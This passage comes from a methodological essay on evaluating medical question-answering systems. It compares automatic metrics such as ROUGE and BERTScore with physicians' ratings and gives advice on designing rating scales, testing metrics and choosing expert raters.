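ROUGE-1 is close to useless on the English sets, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.13. For the skin questions, its Kendall correlation is 0.04. Leaving ties aside, this means it ranks about 52% of answer pairs the same way as the dermatologists, compared with 50% expected by chance.

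BERTScore does much better. On LiveQA it reaches 0.41, ahead of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and just behind Gemini. LiveQA may have suited it, because the answers come from search-based systems of 2017, many of which returned text that had little to do with the question, and an off-topic answer is easier to detect than a wrong dose. BERTScore looks worse on another measure. Yim and colleagues took pairs of systems and checked whether each metric reproduced the experts' verdict of win, loss or tie. On LiveQA, BERTScore did so 29% of the time and the three large model judges 62% to 65%. Ties may account for some of this gap, since a judge limited to three scores will produce ties as often as human graders do, while BERTScore needed an arbitrary cut-off that counted any difference below 0.05 as a tie.

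On the Chinese skin questions, ROUGE-2, which only counts matching pairs of tokens, matches the large judges at 0.38, and on MedDialog BERTScore beats all of them. Yim and colleagues suggest that the metrics did well because the Chinese answers were short. It probably also helped that raters judged consistency with the references, which is close to what a similarity formula measures. ROUGE-2 did much better than ROUGE-1 partly because the software splits Chinese text into single characters, so a pair of characters is often one whole word.

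A metric's success on one question set doesn't guarantee success on another. BLEURT matches GPT-4o on English skin questions but is nearly useless on LiveQA, perhaps because it was trained on single translated sentences and LiveQA's answers are paragraphs long. BERTScore falls from 0.39 on Chinese skin questions to 0.12 on Chinese wound questions, even though the rater and the three systems are the same.

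The large judges are steadier, but a correlation of 0.4 still accounts for only about 16% of the variation in expert scores. They also track omissions less well than errors. On the English skin questions, their correlations averaged 0.32 to 0.39 with ratings of factual accuracy and 0.17 to 0.23 with ratings of completeness.

References help even a judge that can rate answers without them. When Yim and colleagues removed all three references, GPT-4o's average correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.18 on the skin questions and from 0.38 to 0.24 on the wound questions. With one reference, the correlation was 0.42 on the skin questions, slightly higher than with three, but only 0.32 on the wound questions. Whether extra references are worth paying for therefore depends on the questions.

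### Ranking 28 systems by their averages

The strongest evidence for similarity metrics comes from the US National Library of Medicine. In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) collected 2,800 answers from 28 systems to 100 patients' questions about a hospital stay. Each system received the question and an excerpt from a clinical note, and had to reply in at most 75 words, citing sentences from the note. In one case, a relative asked whether an 88-year-old woman had needed the antibiotics she got after a head injury. The note records low oxygen levels and an X-ray that indicated pneumonia.

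Three medical students rated each answer on whether it answered the question, whether it used the evidence in the note, and whether it used general medical knowledge correctly. That made 25,200 judgments. Soni and Demner-Fushman then ranked the systems by the students' scores and by each metric, and compared the rankings.

With clinician-written references, BERTScore's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.56 with the students' ranking of how well the systems answered the question. ROUGE-1, which was weak in MORQA, reached 0.44. A correlation of 0.56 means that BERTScore put about 78% of the 378 possible pairs of systems in the same order as the students did, and about 83 pairs in the opposite order. That would be good enough to discard the weakest third of the systems, but risky for choosing between two of the best.

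The result depended heavily on which reference was used. Soni and Demner-Fushman also tried a substitute that no clinician has to write, made by joining the patient's question to the sentences in the note that experts had labelled essential. With this reference, BERTScore's correlation with the same ratings turned negative, and BLEU's was −0.39. Systems whose answers were more similar to the substitute therefore tended to get lower ratings from the students.

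System M23 shows how this can happen. It had by far the highest BERTScore against the note-based reference, 57.8 on a scale of 100, and by far the lowest against the clinicians' answers, 19.1. It had probably copied sentences from the note. Copied sentences match the note closely but don't tell a worried relative whether the antibiotics were necessary, and Soni and Demner-Fushman report that restating the evidence without addressing the question was the main reason for low ratings. On a score that averages text similarity and correct citation, M23 ranks 23rd with the clinicians' answers as the reference and first with the note-based reference.

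Similarity to the note was the better guide for the criterion of using the evidence. On this criterion, SARI, a word-overlap metric from research on text simplification, reached 0.55 to 0.66, depending on how the researchers combined the students' ratings. So the same metric can be informative or misleading, depending on the reference text and the quality being evaluated.

Several features of this study favoured the metrics. The word limit removed most differences in length, the notes restricted what a correct answer could contain far more than an open question about ear wax does, and the systems varied widely in quality. The raters were also students, who agreed unanimously on only 40% of answers when judging whether the question had been answered. Soni and Demner-Fushman recommend using metrics for quick comparisons and for noticing when a new version has got worse, with experts still reviewing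 ambiguous or high-risk answers.

### Why averages are easier to get right

The findings of MORQA and the hospital study are compatible, because MORQA correlated scores for individual answers while the hospital study correlated averages over 100 cases. Soni and Demner-Fushman also found weaker correspondence when they looked at individual scores.

The same contrast appears in machine translation. Zhang and colleagues report that in a 2018 contest, BLEU's averages for 16 German-to-English systems had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with human averages. For single sentences from the same contest and language pair, Sellam and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.32 between BLEU and human ratings. The two coefficients are on different scales, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it.

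Averaging over many questions cancels most of a metric's random errors, as it does a human rater's, but how much this helps depends on the gap between the systems. Suppose one answer is 0.2 better than another on a scale from 0 to 1, and the metric's error on each answer is random with a standard deviation of 0.5. The metric then scores the better answer higher 61% of the time. If two systems differ by an average of 0.2 over 100 questions, the better system gets the higher average score 99.8% of the time. If they differ by only 0.02, this falls to 61%. A metric that easily separates a good system from a bad one may therefore do little better than chance when comparing two good ones.

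Averaging over more questions does not remove a consistent bias, which can reverse a ranking this close. Suppose the better system leads by 0.02, but the metric adds 0.05 to the score of every answer from the other system because its style is closer to the reference. The metric then picks the better system 34% of the time with 100 questions and only 9% of the time with 1,000, so more data makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

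Sellam and colleagues describe a related problem called quality drift. Systems improve over time, so a metric trained on ratings of translations from 2015 may fail to tell the best systems of 2019 apart. Formulas without training, such as ROUGE, have no ratings to become outdated, but they also have more trouble telling systems apart as the systems improve. Once every system writes fluent, relevant answers, the remaining differences are in doses, warnings and omissions, where word matching is weakest.

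### Tests on newer models

Two studies from 2026 allow a check on this. Ahmed and colleagues used their collection of questions from Bangladesh to test eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. Two physicians scored answers to 200 questions in each of three groups: Bangla in Roman letters, standard Bangla, and English. Comparing the published averages gives these rank correlations between BERTScore and the physicians:

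| Questions | Kendall's correlation, 8 models | Without the weakest model |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla in Roman letters | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Standard Bangla | 0.43 | 0.24 |

The perfect score for Bangla in Roman letters is impressive, though the models differed widely there, with physicians' scores from 2% to 58%. Many models struggled to read the questions, and an answer to a misread question will share little with the reference. On standard Bangla, physicians rated Gemini 3 Flash highest, but it came sixth of eight on BERTScore. On English questions, four models had BERTScores between 46.1 and 46.8, while physicians' scores for them ranged from 50% to 74%.

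The last column of the table leaves out LLaVA-Med, an older medical model whose answers the physicians rated close to zero. Any metric can put such a model last, so including it raises the correlation without showing that the metric can rank the others. With only eight models, a random order would reach a correlation of 0.43 or more about 9% of the time. The physicians' averages also have a margin of error of roughly 8 points, which may explain some of their disagreements with the metric. Because the physicians scored answers against the references, the comparison, if anything, favored BERTScore.

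*MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2026) tested 14 models on 4,969 open questions from French medical exams. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than OpenAI's o3 on ROUGE-1 (16.7 to 16.3 out of 100) and BLEU (2.0 to 1.9). However, a model judge that compared the answers with the references scored o3 higher, 82 to 74. No physician rated these answers, so the judge's ranking could be wrong. But o3 also did better, 73% to 67%, on the multiple-choice questions with one correct option, which are scored without a judge.

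The Kendall correlation between ROUGE-1 and the judge is 0.71 across all 14 models but 0.33 among the seven the judge rated highest. This matches the calculation above, which predicts good agreement over a wide range of quality and poor agreement near the top.

Bazoge also included a baseline that copies the opening words of the question instead of answering it. Its BERTScore was 72.6, against 76.9 for o3, the best model, while the judge gave the baseline 10 and o3 82. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, got a BERTScore of 66.5, below the baseline, although the judge gave it 66. This may be partly because the BERTScores for these French texts came from a language model trained on English. Still, a BERTScore of 72.6 alone would not show a reader that the system had answered nothing, so evaluators should include this baseline.

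### Testing a metric before relying on it

These results vary so much between languages, question types and references that an evaluator can't safely rely on a correlation from another study. The evaluator can instead have experts rate a small sample of answers and check the metric against their ratings.

A workable sample is 50 questions answered by six systems, or 300 answers. At Bologna and colleagues' rating time and fee, two physicians would need about 40 hours and cost about 1,000 dollars. The systems should include the strong ones the evaluator wants to compare, because a single very weak system can make any metric look more accurate than it is. The physicians should rate the answers without seeing the references, since the metrics use those same references and the test would otherwise be circular.

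A much smaller sample would leave the correlation too uncertain to judge the metric. With 300 answers, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval of about 0.30 to 0.49. With 50 answers, the interval is about 0.14 to 0.61, so the metric could be nearly useless or better than any in MORQA. These intervals are too narrow if answers to the same question tend to get similar scores. The analyst can account for this by resampling whole questions with replacement a thousand times, recalculating the correlation each time, and checking how much it varies.

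The evaluator has to test the metric at the level at which it will be used, and should write down the conditions for rejecting it before seeing any results.

| Intended use | What to compare | Reject the metric if |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Average metric score and average rating of each system | It reverses two systems that the ratings clearly separate, or its agreement depends on one very weak system |
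| Noticing when a new version is worse | Scores of the old version and of a copy with planted errors | The copy does not score clearly lower |
| Picking out answers for expert review | Metric score and rating of each answer | It passes more dangerous answers than the evaluator decided in advance to tolerate |

For ranking, the number of systems limits what the test can show. A random ordering of three systems matches the experts' order one time in six, and a random ordering of four matches it one time in 24. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with Turkish-to-English translation, where only five systems took part. The correlation with human averages was 0.50 for the F1 version of BERTScore and 0.05 for the recall version, although both did very well with most other languages. They also created 10,000 artificial systems by choosing, for each sentence, the output of one of the real ones.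 This gives more systems to rank without requiring new outputs, but it also blends the systems' styles, so it can hide a metric's bias towards one of them.

A correlation is the wrong measure of how well a metric picks out dangerous answers, because it can be high even when the metric misses the few cases that matter. It is better to count how many dangerous answers the metric would send to review. If the physicians mark 15 of the 300 answers as dangerous and the evaluator plans to review the 20% with the lowest metric scores, a useless metric will send about three of the 15 to review. Even a metric that sends all 15 could still miss up to 18% of dangerous answers in the long run, because 15 cases are too few to rule that out.

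An evaluator can start two checks on a metric before any physician rates an answer. The first is to compare the metric with trivial baselines, such as the score it gives a copy of the question and the word count of each answer. If real answers score barely higher than the copied question, or if word count later predicts the physicians' ratings as well as the metric does, the metric adds nothing. The second is to take 20 good answers and make two versions of each, one reworded but still correct and one with a "not" removed, a dose multiplied by ten or a warning deleted. A metric that often scores the dangerous version higher, as ROUGE and BLEU do with ibuprofen and warfarin, should not be used to decide which answers skip expert review. It might still rank systems well enough if such errors are rare or equally common in all of them.

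A pass applies only to the kind of question, language and references tested. Changing the reference alone moved M23 from 23rd place to first. The test needs repeating when any of these changes, and when a new generation of models produces answers that are closer together than those in the sample.

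## Designing the rating scale

Before buying ratings, an evaluator decides what physicians will judge and which scores they can give, and these choices can change the result. Bologna and colleagues had the same physicians rate the same answers in two ways. For correctness, doctors' answers ranked last of three sources with one method and first with the other.

### Which criteria to include

Bologna and colleagues drew partly on criteria that Google's researchers wrote for Med-PaLM, a medical language model, and published in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022). In that paper, clinicians answered twelve questions about each reply. One covered agreement with scientific consensus, two covered the severity and likelihood of harm, and six covered evidence of correct or incorrect comprehension, recall and reasoning. The last three covered whether the reply included content it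 shouldn't, left out content it should have included, or gave information that would be wrong for some groups of patients.

The researchers developed these criteria through focus groups and interviews with clinicians in Britain, the US and India. Three clinicians then tried them on 25 answers from each set of questions, and the researchers revised the instructions until the three rated in much the same way. A pilot like this is cheap, since 75 ratings would cost about 125 dollars at the pace and pay of Bologna and colleagues' physicians.

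Separate criteria are useful when a system improves in only one respect, because a single quality score could hide the lack of improvement elsewhere. Google made Med-PaLM by adapting an older model, Flan-PaLM, with examples from clinicians. The share of answers that omitted important information fell from 47.2% for Flan-PaLM to 15.1% for Med-PaLM, close to the 11.1% for clinicians' own answers. The share with inappropriate or incorrect content did not fall. It was 16.1% for Flan-PaLM and 18.7% for Med-PaLM, compared with 1.4% for the clinicians.

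Each extra criterion takes time to rate, and some add little information. Clinicians found evidence of correct recall in 97.8% of other clinicians' answers and 95.4% of Med-PaLM's, so the question about correct recall could barely separate good systems even in 2022. Other questions combine two faults. For example, an answer showed incorrect recall if it mentioned an "irrelevant and/or incorrect fact", which puts a digression and a wrong dose in the same category.

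In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's and physicians' replies to 195 questions from a Reddit forum, using only two scales, one for quality of information and one for empathy. Raters considered accuracy only as part of quality, so readers can't tell from the scores how many replies contained a false statement. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that they had not piloted or validated the scales and that the five raters were coauthors.

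### When one impression colours every score

Extra criteria add little if raters form one impression of an answer and score every criterion to match it (the halo effect). In the Reddit study, quality and empathy scores correlated at 0.59 for physicians' replies and 0.32 for the chatbot's. The halo effect could produce these correlations, but so could real differences between replies, since a one-line reply has little room for information or empathy.

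Experiments that keep the text the same and change only the stated author are more informative. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the Reddit comparison with online participants, who rated replies as more empathic when they believed a physician had written them, regardless of the actual author. Outside medicine, *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes an experiment with literary texts labelled "Human-authored" or "AI-authored". Swapping the labels changed judgments on most criteria, including voice and style, but affected judgments of clarity and coherence less. The halo effect may therefore be weaker for well-defined criteria.

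Researchers usually hide the source of each answer from raters, but raters can often guess it. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice about medicines, three raters identified ChatGPT's answers as AI-written in 69, 70 and 70 of 70 cases. Ayers and colleagues deleted phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", but raters could still have guessed the source from length, since ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52.

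Having raters score each criterion in a separate task also weakens the halo effect. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of research on evaluating generated text, reports that this makes the scores less correlated but costs more. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a further step taken in a contest for systems that turn data into sentences. Raters judged how natural a sentence sounded without seeing the data, so factual errors could not influence the score. A medical evaluator could similarly have one person rate clarity and another rate correctness.

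The extra cost of separating criteria isn't always necessary. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) cites a correlation of 0.69 between fluency and adequacy in machine translation, but finds correlations below 0.5 for most pairs of criteria across six tasks. An evaluator can calculate these correlations from the pilot and separate only the criteria with suspiciously high correlations.

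### How many points

A yes-or-no scale gives a minor slip and a dangerous error the same score, and nobody can define every step of a 100-point scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students score 150 non-medical items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The intraclass correlations for the average of all twelve raters were 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 respectively.

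These figures look almost identical because averaging twelve people's ratings removes most of their individual noise. A medical study can afford something closer to a single rater, for whom the figures imply reliabilities of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. The shortest scale is still the most reliable, though not by much. However, the students could give fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the range of numbers more than the number of options.

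Findings on how many options a rating scale should have are mixed. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-grained scales gave more consistent ratings of text than coarse ones. Bologna and colleagues found that distinguishing "Agree" from "Partially Agree" added variability but no value, and merged their five points into three. Merging works less well for strong models, because an answer with a minor error gets the same score as a flawless one and most answers end up in the top category.

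A five-point scale is a sensible default, because an analyst can merge categories later but can't split them. The evaluator should choose the merging rule after the pilot but before seeing which system wins.

### What each point means

Ayers and colleagues used a quality scale from "very poor" to "very good", but physicians may differ on whether the same answer is "acceptable" or "good". *HealMed* (2026), an evaluation of medical answers in several languages, describes each point on the scale. For agreement with clinical consensus, 5 means full agreement, 4 allows minor imprecision, 3 means the answer isn't clearly wrong but its support is unclear, 2 means part of it conflicts with consensus, and 1 means it clearly opposes consensus. A rater deciding between 2 and 3 can check whether any claim conflicts with consensus.

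The description of a score can also define when an answer becomes unacceptable. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) used a scale from −2 to +2 on which every negative score means unsafe, misleading or otherwise unacceptable content. The analyst can then count unacceptable answers as well as calculate an average score.

The table shows how an evaluator might describe levels of harm for the ear-wax question. The advice is invented.

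| Harm if the patient follows the advice | Example |
|---|---|
| None expected | "Use olive oil for a few days, but no drops if your eardrum has a hole." |
| Mild, passes without treatment | "Flush the ear with cold tap water." |
| Moderate, needs treatment | "Use an ear candle." |
| Severe, lasting injury or death | "If you suddenly go deaf in one ear, it is only wax, so wait a month." |

Med-PaLM's raters chose from similar levels, which the researchers based on a US scheme for reporting harm during healthcare. The researchers caution that the scheme may not be valid for written answers. Even for real incidents, physicians often disagree substantially about how severe the harm is.

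Harm is hard to rate partly because raters may imagine different patients. Advice to flush the ear, with no warning about the eardrum, is harmless for most people but risky for the few whose eardrum is perforated. Asking about severity and likelihood separately helps, as does an instruction such as "rate the worst outcome for any patient who could plausibly have sent this message".

Raters also need a way to indicate that a criterion does not apply. One of Bologna and colleagues' questions was "what causes ringworm?", and it isn't obvious which risks the answer should communicate. Some physicians might choose "Neutral" and others "Disagree" even if they agree about the answer. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* describes ten criteria for health answers with a "not applicable" option. For questions from Reddit, assessors chose it in more than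 30% of their ratings of how well answers cited references.

### Whole answers or single sentences

Bologna and colleagues' study, previously titled *LongQAEval*, directly compared rating whole answers with rating individual sentences. They took 100 questions that patients had sent to K Health, a medical app, and collected three answers to each, from physicians, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Two groups of three physicians split the questions evenly, so each answer had three raters. The raters scored whole answers and, separately, up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer, highlighted in context. They could consult a codebook of definitions and examples throughout.

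The table gives agreement as Randolph's kappa. Sentences have two kappas because Bologna and colleagues calculated agreement twice, once with three options per sentence and once after reducing each answer's sentences to a single yes or no. The average scores run from 0 to 1 and appear in the order physicians, GPT-4, Llama.

| Criterion | Kappa, whole answers | Kappa, sentences | Scores, whole answers | Scores, sentences |
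|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90, 0.88 | 0.78, 0.92, 0.93 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.93 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32, 0.29 | 0.70, 0.91, 0.94 | 0.64, 0.79, 0.74 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.03, 0.20, 0.38 | 0.29, 0.31, 0.31 |

Based on these results, Bologna and colleagues recommend rating correctness for each sentence and relevance for the whole answer. The case for rating relevance this way is strong, because raters can judge much more easily whether a whole answer addresses the question than whether each sentence does. If the question is what causes ringworm, a sentence explaining that it is a fungal infection answers it, but raters could reasonably disagree about whether the next sentence, on how the rash looks, is relevant.

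The higher agreement on correctness may be partly an artefact of Randolph's kappa. Sentence scores averaged about 0.97, so nearly every rating must have been at the top of the scale. If two people each marked a random 97% of sentences correct, they would agree 94% of the time, and their kappa on a three-option scale would be 0.91. The same rough calculation for whole answers, which averaged 0.88, gives a kappa of 0.68. The measured values of 0.90 and 0.74 are close to these, so they don't show that the physicians found the same errors. An analyst would have to count how often two physicians flagged the same sentence to find out.

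Rating answers sentence by sentence took nearly twice as long as rating them whole (460 seconds against 239). The physicians found the sentence-rating instructions harder to follow (2.56 against 3.05 on a five-point scale of ease) but reported less frustration, and they were equally confident with both methods. One physician found rating sentences "tricky" because they still had to put the highlighted text in context. Sentence ratings can also miss an error that arises only when sentences are combined, such as two doses that are safe separately but not together.

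### Why shorter answers scored lower

Bologna and colleagues plausibly suspect that the physicians' answers received lower whole-answer scores for correctness because they were shorter. They averaged 106 tokens, compared with 124 for GPT-4's and 170 for Llama's. A rater scoring a whole answer may take more text as a sign of more knowledge, but can't give credit for the other sentences when scoring only one.

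Length can't be the whole explanation, however. Llama's answers were 37% longer than GPT-4's but scored practically the same for correctness, while GPT-4's were only 17% longer than the physicians' and scored far higher. Raters got all three answers to a question in the same batch, so the contrast between each brief physician answer and the two fuller ones may have contributed. Omissions may also have lowered the physicians' scores. The codebook's definition of correctness doesn't cover missing information, but the physicians' answers scored only 0.03 for communicating risks, and raters who noticed that gap may have marked them down on other measures too.

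Ayers and colleagues' results also suggest that length affects ratings. Raters preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of comparisons overall, in 71.4% where the physician's reply was longer than the median, and in 62.0% where it was in the longest quarter. But physician replies in the longest quarter had as few as about 62 words, while three quarters of the chatbot's replies had at least 168, so even the longest physician replies were mostly much shorter than the chatbot's.

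A longer answer may also deserve a higher score because it covers more. The experiment in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) used language models as judges and shows how to distinguish this from a preference for length itself. Among answers to the same question, length and score had a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. Yet one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as another's and got almost the same average score, 0.868 against 0.875. The judges were rewarding coverage of the marking criteria, which usually takes more words.

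Human raters don't always favour longer answers either. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, raters put physicians' answers (median 77 words) above ChatGPT's (median 186 words). But they could recognise ChatGPT's answers and may have marked them down for their source.

An evaluator can test for length bias by padding a few answers with true but unnecessary background and having new raters score them. If the correctness scores go up, the raters are rewarding length. Limiting all systems to the same number of words, as Soni and Demner-Fushman did with their hospital questions, removes much of this bias but also makes the answers differ from what the systems would normally write.

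### Why omitted risks are hard to rate

Agreement on risk disclosure was low with both methods. When the six physicians each repeated six of their ratings, they gave the same score in 35 of 36 cases for correctness but in only 17 for risk disclosure. The sample is small, but it suggests that the physicians disagreed with each other and were also unsure of their own standards.

According to Bologna and colleagues, a rater checking for omissions has to work out what the answer should have said. False statements, by contrast, are already on the page. To notice that an answer about ear wax lacks a warning, the rater must remember that flushing is risky with a perforated eardrum and then decide whether this patient needed to know. Three physicians may each consider different warnings necessary.

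*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) evaluated Google's successor to Med-PaLM. Three physicians rated each answer to 140 medical questions. Agreement between them, measured by Randolph's kappa, was above 0.8 for ten of the twelve rating questions. It was lower, but still above 0.6, for whether the answer missed important content and whether it contained unnecessary content, which both depend on a view of what a complete answer would contain.

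A reference answer would let raters check for the same warnings instead of each recalling their own. Losing this consistency is a hidden drawback of doing without references. But the reference must be complete, and the ear-wax reference is not, because it has no eardrum warning. A short list of required warnings, written as yes-or-no criteria, would serve the same purpose if a physician checked it first.

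### Rating three sentences out of six

Bologna and colleagues recommend rating only three sentences per answer to save time. Scores based on three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores based on six. Random sampling doesn't bias average scores, so it suits comparisons between systems.

The correlation is high partly because the three sentences are among the six. Even if the ratings of an answer's sentences were unrelated, the average of three would correlate at about 0.71 (the square root of 3/6) with the average of six. Rating three sentences instead of six may also take more than half of the 460 seconds, because a physician has to read the question and the surrounding text however many sentences are highlighted. Even half would be 230 seconds, about the same as for a whole answer.

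Rating a random sample of an answer's sentences is a poor way to find dangerous advice. If one sentence in a six-sentence answer tells patients to flush the ear even with a perforated eardrum, a random sample of three will miss it half the time. If 15 of 300 six-sentence answers each contain one such sentence, raters will see only about seven or eight of the 15. In an eight-sentence answer, rating three sentences misses the dangerous one five times in eight, and rating six still misses it a quarter of the time.

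The evaluator can avoid this at no extra cost by giving raters different sentences. If one physician rates the first, third and fifth sentences and another rates the second, fourth and sixth, together they cover every sentence. With a third rater, half the sentences get a second rating. Another option is to add one question about the whole answer, such as whether any part of it would be unsafe to follow.

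### Scores or a choice between two answers

A rater can also compare two answers and pick the better one. Physicians then don't need to agree on what counts as "good" or "acceptable", and the comparison can reveal differences too small for a five-point scale. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) reports that when Belz and Kow tried both methods on computer-written weather reports and descriptions of objects, comparisons were more sensitive than ratings to differences between systems and varied less from rater to rater.

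The evidence from medicine is less clear. Google's researchers found few differences between Med-PaLM 2 and physicians when raters scored answers to 140 questions separately. When raters instead chose between the two answers to each of 1,066 questions, they preferred the model's on eight of nine criteria and the physicians' only for avoiding inaccurate or irrelevant content. But the larger set of questions alone would have cut the margin of error by a factor of about 2.8, so the change in rating method may not be why more differences appeared. Med-PaLM 2's answers were also more than twice as long as the physicians', with a median of 794 characters against 337.5.

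Choosing between two answers doesn't show whether either is acceptable, and the choice can depend on qualities the evaluator cares less about. Ayers and colleagues collected both choices and scores, and in some of their examples the two disagree. For a question about a head injury, all three raters preferred the chatbot's reply, although they gave the physician's a higher average score for quality (4.67 against 4.33). The chatbot's reply scored far higher for empathy. For a question about a lingering cough, two of the three preferred the physician's reply, although the chatbot's had higher average scores for both quality and empathy.

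Elhassan and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale, in 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, got failing scores in 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings. The second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, second from last, failed in 6.8%. The models did not all answer the same questions, so we can't use these figures to rank them for safety, but they show that a high preference ranking doesn't guarantee harmless answers.

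The clinicians' choices depended slightly more on length, clarity and completeness than on accuracy and harmlessness. Elhassan and colleagues call the first three surface features, but completeness is not superficial if the missing part is a warning. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that assertive, wordy or flattering answers sway model judges more when they choose between answers than when they score each one separately, though physicians may be less easily swayed.

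Kocaman (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, tried to keep the advantages of having raters choose between answers while recording when both were bad. Three physicians compared GPT-4o with two medical models, and could also choose "neutral" or "none". For the factuality of clinical summaries, they chose the smaller medical model 47% of the time, GPT-4o 25% and "neutral" 22%. The remaining 6% or so were "none", which a forced choice would have counted as wins for one model or the other. On open-ended medical questions, GPT-4o and the smaller medical model did about equally well.

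Kocaman works for John Snow Labs, the company that trained the winning model. The paper declares no conflicts of interest. It describes the physicians as employees in one place and as external contractors in another. The physicians did not know which model had written each answer, but the company chose the tasks and criteria. One criterion was conciseness, and Kocaman acknowledges that the company's models may have done well on it because they were trained to be brief.

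The physicians' agreement on factuality was close to zero, with single-rater intraclass correlations between −0.10 and 0.14 when they compared the smaller model with GPT-4o. Yet when they rated the answers again two weeks later, about 83% of their choices were the same. Each physician probably had a fairly stable idea of what made one answer more factual than another, and these ideas differed, since random carelessness would not produce such consistent choices. A more precise definition of factuality might improve agreement, but adding questions would not.

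Asking raters to choose between answers also introduces order effects. A rater who slightly favours whichever answer comes first will favour a system that always comes first, so Google's researchers, Ayers and colleagues, and Kocaman all randomised the order. None of their papers gives the size of the effect in its main results, but it is easy to measure by counting how often the first answer wins. If position doesn't matter, the first answer should win about 46% to 54% of 585 randomly ordered comparisons. The order of the questions can matter too. Ayers and colleagues' raters picked the better reply before scoring both for quality and empathy, so they may have adjusted their scores to justify the choice.

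When raters choose between two answers, the work grows quickly with the number of systems. Comparing every pair takes three comparisons per question for three systems and 45 for ten, and each involves reading two answers. Comparing every system with one fixed competitor takes only nine per question for ten systems, but gives less information about how the others compare with each other. Choices are therefore most useful for deciding between two or three good systems. If the evaluator also needs to know whether the answers are safe, raters can score each answer first and then choose between them, with "neither is acceptable" among the options.

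## Choosing raters and dividing their time

Even with a well-designed scale, the scores depend on who does the rating. The evaluator has to decide who is expert enough to rate, how many people should rate each answer, and what to do when they disagree.

### Who is expert enough

The expertise a rater needs depends on the criterion. Almost anyone can judge whether an answer is readable, and any general practitioner can judge advice on ear wax, but checking a chemotherapy dose may take an oncologist. Local experience can matter as much as seniority. Mwaniki and colleagues, whose criteria included whether an answer suited local culture and resources, used six family physicians who had practised in Kenya for 10 to 16 years.

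Specialists who rate cases outside their specialty can appear to disagree with other raters when they actually lack the expertise to judge. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients for realism in 41 scenarios, and their kappa was −0.06. One of them, a gastroenterologist, answered "comparable" in 22 scenarios, most of them unrelated to gastroenterology. Agreement rose sharply when the researchers kept only the other 19 scenarios. But dropping one rater's undecided verdicts would probably raise agreement whatever the reason for them, so the rise doesn't prove that the gastroenterologist lacked the expertise to choose. Evaluators can identify such cases by offering "outside my expertise" as a separate option from "no difference".

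Deeper expertise may also change what a rater looks for. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied this outside medicine in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, using long computer-written reports on computer science research questions. Four experts first rated reports on questions they had picked as close to their own field. The same four and a fifth expert then wrote questions on subjects they knew intimately and rated the reports that answered them. The researchers compared both sets of ratings with a model judge's.

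The judge agreed with the experts on overall preference 65.0% of the time on subjects near their field and 57.3% of the time on subjects deep within it. For relevance, agreement was 43.3% near their field and 54.7% deep within it. When the experts reviewed relevance ratings on which the judge had disagreed with them, they deferred to the judge more often near their field and called the difference a matter of opinion more often on their own subjects. Hwang and colleagues advise hiring deep experts for criteria that need detailed knowledge, and near-experts when the ratings are meant to represent a general user.

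That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. With only 60 and 75 comparisons, chance alone could easily produce a gap of eight points. The two sets of questions also differed, and agreement with a model judge doesn't show who was right.

An evaluator can test candidates directly instead of relying on their titles. Suppose each candidate rates 20 answers, 10 of which contain a planted error, such as a dose ten times too high, and must catch at least eight of the errors. A candidate with a 90% chance of catching each error passes 93% of the time, and one with a 50% chance passes about 5% of the time. The other 10 answers should be sound, to expose candidates who mark everything down.

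Training helps raters apply the criteria in the same way. Soni and Demner-Fushman had a physician review each medical student's first five ratings. The physician corrected misunderstandings of the criteria but left differences of opinion alone. This is a good rule, because training raters out of those differences would make them agree without making their ratings more valid.

Trained and qualified clinicians still disagree. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, published in October 2026, presents a rubric with ten criteria, each rated on a four-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Fifteen clinicians used it to give 9,600 ratings to 250 items, mostly written answers. Depending on the task, two clinicians chose the same option 30.8% to 53.4% of the time. When the researchers merged the four steps into "agree" and "disagree", agreement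 between clinicians rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. They conclude that much of the variation was in how strongly clinicians agreed or disagreed, not in whether they agreed.

However, merging options can only raise agreement. At the low end, two clinicians still disagreed four times in ten about the direction or about whether the criterion applied. They may have had different standards in mind. The instructions told them to imagine an expert's answer before scoring, and eight of the 15 felt only "somewhat confident" about doing so.

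### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

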